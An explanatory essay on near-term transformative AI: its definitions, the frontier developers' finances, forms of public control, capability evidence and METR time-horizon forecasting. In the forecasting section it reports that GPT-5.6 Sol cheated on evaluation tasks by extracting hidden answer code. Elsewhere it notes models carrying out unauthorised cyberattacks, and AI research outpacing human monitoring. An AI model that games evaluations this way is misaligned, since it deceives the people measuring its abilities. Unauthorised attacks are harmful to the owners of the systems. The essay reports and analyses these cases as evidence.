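# Near-term transformative AI: private development, public control and the problem of forecasting

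## What is near-term transformative AI, and who is building it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No AI system has done this yet, but some of the people who build the most capable systems expect one to do so in the near term, which here means within about five years. A handful of private companies build these systems, and they largely decide for themselves what to train, what to use internally and what to release. Whether public authorities should take over some or all of those decisions is now a serious political question.

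### A definition by effect

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave the background to a plan by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. Karnofsky judged the agricultural and industrial revolutions to be the most significant developments in history, and defined transformative AI as AI that precipitates "a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either of them.

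That definition leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways. First, AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. Second, they could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, for roughly what it costs to employ people. Third, AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could be the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky admitted that neither version strictly implies the other, and neither requires a machine that thinks like a person.

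Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They tend to underestimate the scale of change it describes, perhaps because the term "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Open Philanthropy's note charts six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than anything the Black Death or the two world wars produced.

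Defining a technology by its effect means that nobody can confirm that a system qualifies until the effect has arrived or at least become unavoidable. An effect can become unavoidable long before it arrives. Open Philanthropy suggests that the outcome of the industrial revolution may have been more or less settled by 1810, when most of its impact still lay ahead.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to make the idea more precise by dividing it into three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, which no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. The levels differ in how broad and extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most of the important parts of life, as electricity did, and probably raises productivity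 across the economy. Radically transformative AI also shifts long-run measures of human progress, which only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done.

Writers use "transformative" for different degrees of change. Karnofsky uses it for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call the radical level, while a writer who compares AI to electricity means a much smaller change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lower levels are still useful for showing how much could change before anything revolutionary happens. They thought that wider use of surveillance tools or drone swarms might be enough for the narrow level without any further technical advance. They also pointed out that no single invention is known to have caused a radical transformation on its own, though clusters of inventions have. AI may turn out to be such a cluster.

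### AGI, superintelligence and "powerful AI"

Three neighbouring terms describe what a machine can do and leave its effect on the world open.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed meaning. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They adapt the test batteries that psychologists use on people and convert the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this human standard, arguing that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the test highly for being measurable, though it notes some doubt about whether answering prompts well is enough to pass. The systems of 2024 and 2025 failed the test. They were strong on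 knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories.

Superintelligence is a much higher standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, uses the word to mean an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every field.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, repeats a definition he first gave in 2024. Such a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and it carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".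 He thinks it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. If it sped up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, it would be transformative, because that term depends only on the effect. This would be true even if it remembered nothing from one project to the next and was mediocre at everything outside the laboratory. But it would not then be AGI on the test-battery definition, which requires every ability, including long-term memory. Nor would it be superintelligent, or "powerful AI", which has to excel in most fields. A government that waited for AGI before acting could therefore miss this system altogether. Conversely, a machine that passed every test an educated adult can pass, but cost fifty times a salary to run,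 would be AGI and might change rather little.

### The companies and their money

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX.

Anthropic's accounts are the easiest to read because the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes the offering as the largest IPO in history. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) cites the updated prospectus for revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. By the end of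 October, sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

OpenAI is still private, and its revenue figures are less certain. Press reports in September put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, gives close to $50 billion for the end of that month. One explanation for the gap is that the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships, to make comparison with Anthropic easier. Annualised revenue is also an imprecise measure, since it is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve.

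The field is narrower when measured by spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, most of it for chips and data centers. The figure for SpaceX comes from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting, which also gives a plan of $278 billion for 2027.

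| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Part in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Sells computing; owns nearly 15% of Anthropic |
| Google | $195–205 billion | Develops models, sells computing; owns about 13% of Anthropic |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Sells computing; has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Develops models |
| SpaceX | $88.1 billion | Owns xAI; sells computing to Anthropic |

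These totals are higher than the cost of training a model, because much of the equipment serves customers, including those of ordinary cloud services. Anthropic's history is a better guide to what a newcomer would face. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $8.1 billion, including $1.5 billion for a legal settlement, on revenue of $4.6 billion. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure alone. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its contracts for future computing at about $630 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) lists commitments of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, $114.5 billion to Google through 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through 2036. A new entrant would therefore have to raise tens of billions of dollars before it earned much, then look for chips and data centres when its rivals have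 already reserved capacity for years ahead.

Size also helps a company grow further, at least by OpenAI's account. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that revenue had closely followed computing capacity, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025 while annualised revenue more than tripled, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. Investors' patience limits the spending. Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, and that the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results.

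### Where someone can decide

A frontier model passes through a series of stages on its way to the public, and at each of them somebody could say no.

Developing transformative AI begins with buying compute, the computing power used for training. The developer's managers make this decision together with the investors who pay and the suppliers who agree to sell. Developers commit large sums early. Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of its contracts by value, or some $441 billion, even if it does not use the capacity. Such commitments make it expensive for a company to slow down later, even for a good reason.

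Next, the developer trains the model by running those chips for weeks or months to produce its weights, the long list of numbers that determines its behaviour. The developer also makes the decisions at this stage. In the United States, a 2023 executive order briefly required companies to notify the government of plans to train any model using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), outline their precautions and share the results of certain safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that companies never had to run any particular test, and that the new administration reversed the order in January 2025.

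Internal deployment follows, when a company's own staff use the model before outsiders can. The public may not know that the model exists. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that catastrophe could begin at this stage or earlier. A thief could steal the weights, an insider could misuse the model, or the model could speed up AI research beyond what people can monitor. AI is already speeding up this research. Amodei wrote in January that it was writing much of the code at Anthropic and substantially accelerating work on successor models.

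In a limited release, the developer gives access to chosen customers or testers, and in a public release, to anyone who signs up. Either way, the model stays on machines the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests or withdraw access. It can also decide not to release a model at all. In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after concluding that the model did not meet its safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

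Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, run it on their own hardware and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot undo the release.

By default, then, the company decides at every stage. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and not to bend to business or political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reprinted his message. The promise is reassuring if one trusts the company, but in making it Amodei also claimed the decision for the company. The US government has tested that claim as a customer. When Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, the administration designated it a supply-chain risk to national security, and the two sides went to court.

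### What public control could mean

Private leadership is unusual for a technology with military importance. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where she sees a larger role for the state. The contrast is strongest for the atomic bomb, since the US Army directed the Manhattan Project and the government owned the plants, although private firms built and ran many of them under contract. Telecommunications fits least well, because a private company built most of the American telephone network.

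Public control means that public authorities hold some of the rights to decide over development or release. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, discuss light forms such as reporting duties and government testing. They also cite the far end of the range, a proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that Washington should eventually forbid private work on transformative AI and run its own project. The main forms are these:

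- Disclosure rules: developers must tell a public body what they are training and what their tests found.
- Official testing: a government body examines models before release, with or without the power to block them.
- Licensing: nobody may train or release certain models without prior approval.
- Compulsory contracts: the state orders companies to do specified work or directs where scarce chips go.
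- A public option: the state funds an AI system and offers it alongside private ones.
- Part-ownership: the state holds shares in a developer, perhaps with votes or a board seat.
- Nationalisation: the state takes over a company or its key assets.
- A state-run project: the government gathers frontier development into one programme under its own direction.

These are less distinct than the list suggests. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the US government might reach something close to nationalisation without buying or seizing any shares. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. If a government project used those powers to claim most of the advanced chips, no private company could train a frontier model. She writes that a literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but whether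 it would work in practice is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

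## What could these systems do within a few years?

The case for using any of these powers depends on what frontier models can do. Their developers expect a great deal. In late November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that AI could soon be the largest contributor to progress "across nearly every field" and that coming models could automate AI research itself, as Common Dreams reported. Wang runs a laboratory that is trying to build such models, so his forecast is weak evidence on its own. Test results and finished work are better evidence, and 2026 produced plenty of both.

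### AI research

Progress in AI research would speed up progress in other fields. A model that could do the work of the people who train models would help build a better successor, which would help build the next one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic has published the most direct measurement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated the share of its own AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. The rise is steep, but Anthropic sells Claude and used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and did not find one.

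The two findings are more compatible than they seem. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly, or make possible a lot of useful research that nobody would otherwise have tried.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently tested agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. They gave the agents research questions from two papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

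Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. Both models also have stronger successors, but the pattern is still informative. The agents could build and run experiments, but they fell short of what specialists need to accept a result, which presumably includes choosing the right experiment and understanding what it shows. Those skills are the hardest parts of research to test automatically, so perhaps also the hardest to train.

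### Breaking into computers

Success is much easier to recognise in hacking, because an intruder either gets in or does not. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

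The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. But many real organisations are not well defended, and frontier models have already carried out unauthorised attacks outside simulations, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes.

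On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserves the level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex one level lower, and only as a precaution.

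The rating is OpenAI's own judgment. A high rating helps promote a model but also limits who can use it, so it is hard to guess whether a company would bias the rating upward or downward. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers. This restriction is sensible, but it means few outsiders can check the claim.

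### Mathematics

The most striking results of the autumn were in mathematics. In September OpenAI said its models had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Six weeks later, mathematicians thought the Navier–Stokes proof looked correct but had not finished vetting it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

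Then, on 20 November, an Anthropic mathematician named Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The first news reports called the claim unverified, and some were still doing so a week later, but by then this was out of date. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.)

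The proof is about 17 million lines of code, so nobody had read it. The communities instead ruled out the ways a machine-checked proof can mislead. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output. Two independent tools compared the final theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which specialists had already vetted, to make sure Alpöge had not proved something subtly different. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the argument. Two of those checkers come with a proof, based on standard set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. The checked proof covers the classical hypothesis, and Alpöge says his method also settles a broader version.

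Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the division of labour as Alpöge tells it. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier area. Stepanov's proof depends on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", and he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it supplied. The work took six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. By this account, a first-rate mathematician chose the direction and the model went further than he could follow. Claude's role was well beyond that of a research assistant, though still far short of choosing its own problems.

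A proof can be correct before anyone understands it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, pointed out that no human fully understands this one, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran the check on his own computer, told Eisenstadt and Metz that mathematicians will need years to work out how the proof can be applied (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

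Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the part of Lean that checks proofs is a small program that applies rules mechanically and is nothing like a language model. A model can make thousands of wrong attempts at a step and discard them, because the checker reliably identifies the right one. Few other kinds of work have such a reliable check, so it would be rash to infer from the Riemann proof that Claude will soon do equally well in medicine or law.

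### Cryptography

In cryptography, a new theorem can do direct damage, because encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude produced an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

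On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. The US government published both in 2024 to protect against future quantum computers. One of the papers gives a quantum algorithm that would beat earlier methods on very large versions of these problems. At the sizes used in practice, it is far slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

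The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, had seen the work two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the computation required "galactic" and concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but leaves open whether an improved version would pose a practical threat. It also welcomed other findings in the release that strengthen the case for a different family of lattices. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits points out in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* that outsiders cannot test an attack designed for a computer that does not exist yet.

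Two days later the US government issued two statements that seemed to contradict each other. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the AI companies' new discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, and urged an immediate move to stronger encryption. The same day, the NSA said in a joint statement with two other federal cyber offices that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. The White House and the leading AI companies repeated the second assessment on 3 December, according to CNA (2026).

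The difference is partly one of audience. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the urgent call went to the owners, operators and vendors of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. Spies can copy encrypted data today and keep it until they can read it, and the NSA says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A weakness that nobody can exploit for ten years is therefore already a problem for a secret that must last thirty, but it matters much less for a card payment.

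Outsiders still do not know what the companies found. According to the Hindustan Times article *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, but would not say which companies had reported it. The experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The public record supports them, but it does not include the finding that prompted the warning.

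Replacing the old encryption will take far longer than finding its weaknesses. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies must move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and to new digital signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035. Replacement is slow partly because many applications and devices carry their own cryptography, so organisations have to update each one separately.

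### Biology and persuasion

The worry in biology is that a model could guide an untrained person through work that used to require years of laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices, who spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks that stood in for the stages of virus work. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet.

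In the main result, the two groups did not differ significantly. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it. So few people succeeded that the trial was unlikely to detect any but a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and in a later analysis of the pooled data, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal.

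The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which no comparable trial seems to have tested. Beginners are also not the only concern, because someone who has good laboratory skills but lacks one piece of specialist knowledge could get more out of a model than a novice who lacks those skills.

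Persuasion requires no laboratory skills. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The participants had agreed to listen, whereas most people shut the door on canvassers and delete unsolicited emails, so the result applies only once a conversation has started. But unlike a canvasser, an AI system can hold many conversations at once.

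### Ten thousand ordinary researchers

In most of these fields, the number of AI systems could matter more than how intelligent each one is. Amodei's "country of geniuses" consists of millions of fast copies of one model. The reasoning is easier to see in a smaller example with less capable copies and invented numbers.

Suppose that a human researcher produces one useful result a week. A copy of the model works 20 times as fast, so it makes 20 attempts a week, but only 5% of them are any good. That comes to one useful result a week. Its speed and its unreliability cancel out, and the copy is worth exactly one ordinary researcher. Now run 10,000 copies:

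10,000 copies × 20 attempts × 0.05 useful = 10,000 useful results a week

By running many copies of the model, the developer has acquired the equivalent of 10,000 researchers without improving the model itself, whereas a single flawless copy running at the same speed would match only 20.

This assumes that somebody can tell the good results from the bad. The copies make 200,000 attempts a week, of which 10,000 are useful. Suppose the company employs 500 reviewers, who can each check 20 attempts a week. Together they can check only a twentieth of the attempts, so they find 500 of the 10,000 useful results.

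| Arrangement | Useful results a week |
|---|---|
| One human researcher | 1 |
| One copy, 5% of attempts useful | 1 |
| One flawless copy | 20 |
| 10,000 copies, unlimited checking | 10,000 |
| 10,000 copies, 500 human reviewers | 500 |
| 20,000 copies, 500 human reviewers | 500 |
| 10,000 better copies (10% useful), 500 human reviewers | 1,000 |
| 10,000 copies, software filter, then 500 human reviewers | about 3,450 |

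Once review is the bottleneck, running more copies doesn't increase output, but doubling the share of good attempts doubles it. Filtering out bad attempts before review helps even more. The last row assumes software that discards 90% of the bad attempts and keeps all the good ones, so about a third of the attempts that reach reviewers are good. A perfect filter would remove the bottleneck, and the proof checker Lean provides roughly that in mathematics.

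Laboratory time is a different kind of limit. A project might need 60 weeks of reading, design and analysis and 40 weeks of growing cells and waiting for them. If the desk work went 20 times as fast, it would take 3 weeks, but the whole project would still take 43, making it only about 2.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast desk work would leave the 40 weeks in the laboratory. A company could run more projects side by side if it had enough laboratories. In AI research, chips impose a similar limit, since experiments need the same hardware that runs the copies.

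The example overstates what 10,000 copies of one model could do in one respect: because they have had the same training, they will tend to try the same ideas and make the same mistakes, unlike 10,000 people. It may also understate what they could do, because it treats the bottlenecks as fixed. The copies could work on choosing better experiments, replacing some of them with simulation or automating the laboratory. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI could change the world is about how quickly such workarounds would arrive.

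### Why the economy may move slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's effects would arrive slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages: inventing better methods, building useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and similar institutions have good reason to wait for proof that a system is reliable.

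Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, however quickly the models improve. Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they had rebuilt the factories and reorganised the work to suit electric power.

Software offers a test of this, because programmers took up AI early and face few legal or physical obstacles. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% while releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If writing code had been the main obstacle, releases should have grown about as fast as coding activity. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for releasing it,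 which looks much like the review bottleneck in the example. Demand also seems limited, because users have no more time to try new programs than before.

One fair objection to the comparison with electricity is that a capable model can help with its own adoption by writing the connecting software, training the staff and drafting the safety case, whereas electricity could not help a factory owner redesign a steam-age factory. Customers are also paying faster than the precedent would suggest, as the growth of Anthropic's sales in 2026 shows. But revenue measures only what customers spend, and judging by the software figures, they may be getting less finished work than they hoped. Present evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view of productivity in the next few years, though that could change quickly if models learned to check their own work reliably.

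Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow adoption will limit AI's effects is weaker when AI can affect an organisation that hasn't adopted it. A hospital must approve a diagnostic system before it can help patients, but criminals can use a model to break into a bank without the bank's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first. That is true, but defenders must also install the repairs, which can take organisations years. Repairs to some of the US government's encryption are not due to be finished until 2035.

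## How well can their arrival be forecast?

Forecasters disagree by decades about how quickly AI will advance. In November 2026, some thought AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027, while a panel of experts surveyed that spring expected AGI around 2050. This disagreement makes it hard to judge whether 2035 is soon enough to finish replacing the US government's old encryption, since that depends on what AI can do by then.

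Forecasts differ partly because forecasters ask different questions. Some ask when a model will be able to do a particular task, such as a month of programming. Others ask whether progress will then continue at the same pace, speed up or stall, or what will happen to jobs, governments and wars as a result. A forecaster could get the date of a capability exactly right and still be wrong by decades about the economy. Most published forecasts give dates for capabilities, which are the easiest of these to measure.

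### Extending a trend

The measure forecasters most often extrapolate is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and times them. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

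A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model is usually several times faster. Its chance of success varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

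Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the estimated rate depends on the starting year. Using an enlarged set of tasks released in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The estimate since 2024 had been 108.9 days on the old tasks, so changing the tasks alone shortened it by almost a fifth.

Suppose we want to know when the horizon will reach a working month, about 167 hours. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16, the number of doublings needed is:

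log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

At METR's three doubling times, that takes about 300, 443 or 665 days, until January 2027, June 2027 or January 2028. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

| Doubling time | Starting from 55 hours | From 16 hours | From 8.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 142 days | 300 days | 381 days |
| 130.8 days | 210 days | 443 days | 562 days |
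| 196.5 days | 315 days | 665 days | 844 days |

The full range is roughly 140 to 845 days, or from August 2026, which has already passed, to July 2028. Even this range understates the uncertainty. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the calculation starts at the limit of what METR can measure and extrapolates beyond it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the other times are estimates.

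A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a month's work. The forum user tdko pointed out that in August 2025 GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but 25 minutes at 80%. If that ratio held, models would reach a horizon of one working month at 80% about two and a half doublings after reaching it at 50%, or between seven and sixteen months later.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easy stretch could overstate recent progress. Still, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for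 Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. Both horizons are well beyond the easy stretch, so it cannot explain all of the rapid growth.

A model with a time horizon of one working month would complete month-long, neatly specified programming tasks about half the time, but most jobs contain little work of that sort. METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of software work that a computer can score, and METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

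### When the measurement breaks down

METR's method ran into a different problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If the horizon doubles every 130.8 days, it would reach a working month in 508 days when cheating counts as failure and in 161 days when those attempts are discarded. When cheating counts as success, it would already have passed a working month.

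METR considered none of the values robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. The judgment was reasonable, but it used the trend to interpret a measurement that should have tested the trend.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays *MIT Technology Review*. But judgment is lagging behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

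Data from real work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October, OpenAI's agents still failed slightly more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, although in March METR had put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. The gap is large enough to matter even though the models and scoring differ.

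Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is right about the current level of ability, but the growth is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam replies that at 80% success, progress from June to October was far slower than the forecasts implied. Both can be true if the length of task that agents can sometimes complete is growing faster than the length they can complete reliably. A company that wants to stop supervising its agents needs them to be reliable.

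### Modelling AI research

A trend line leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, tries to account for this with a model that has two main milestones on the way to superintelligence. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, at which point the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the model, AI systems speed up research as they approach these milestones, so later milestones arrive sooner.

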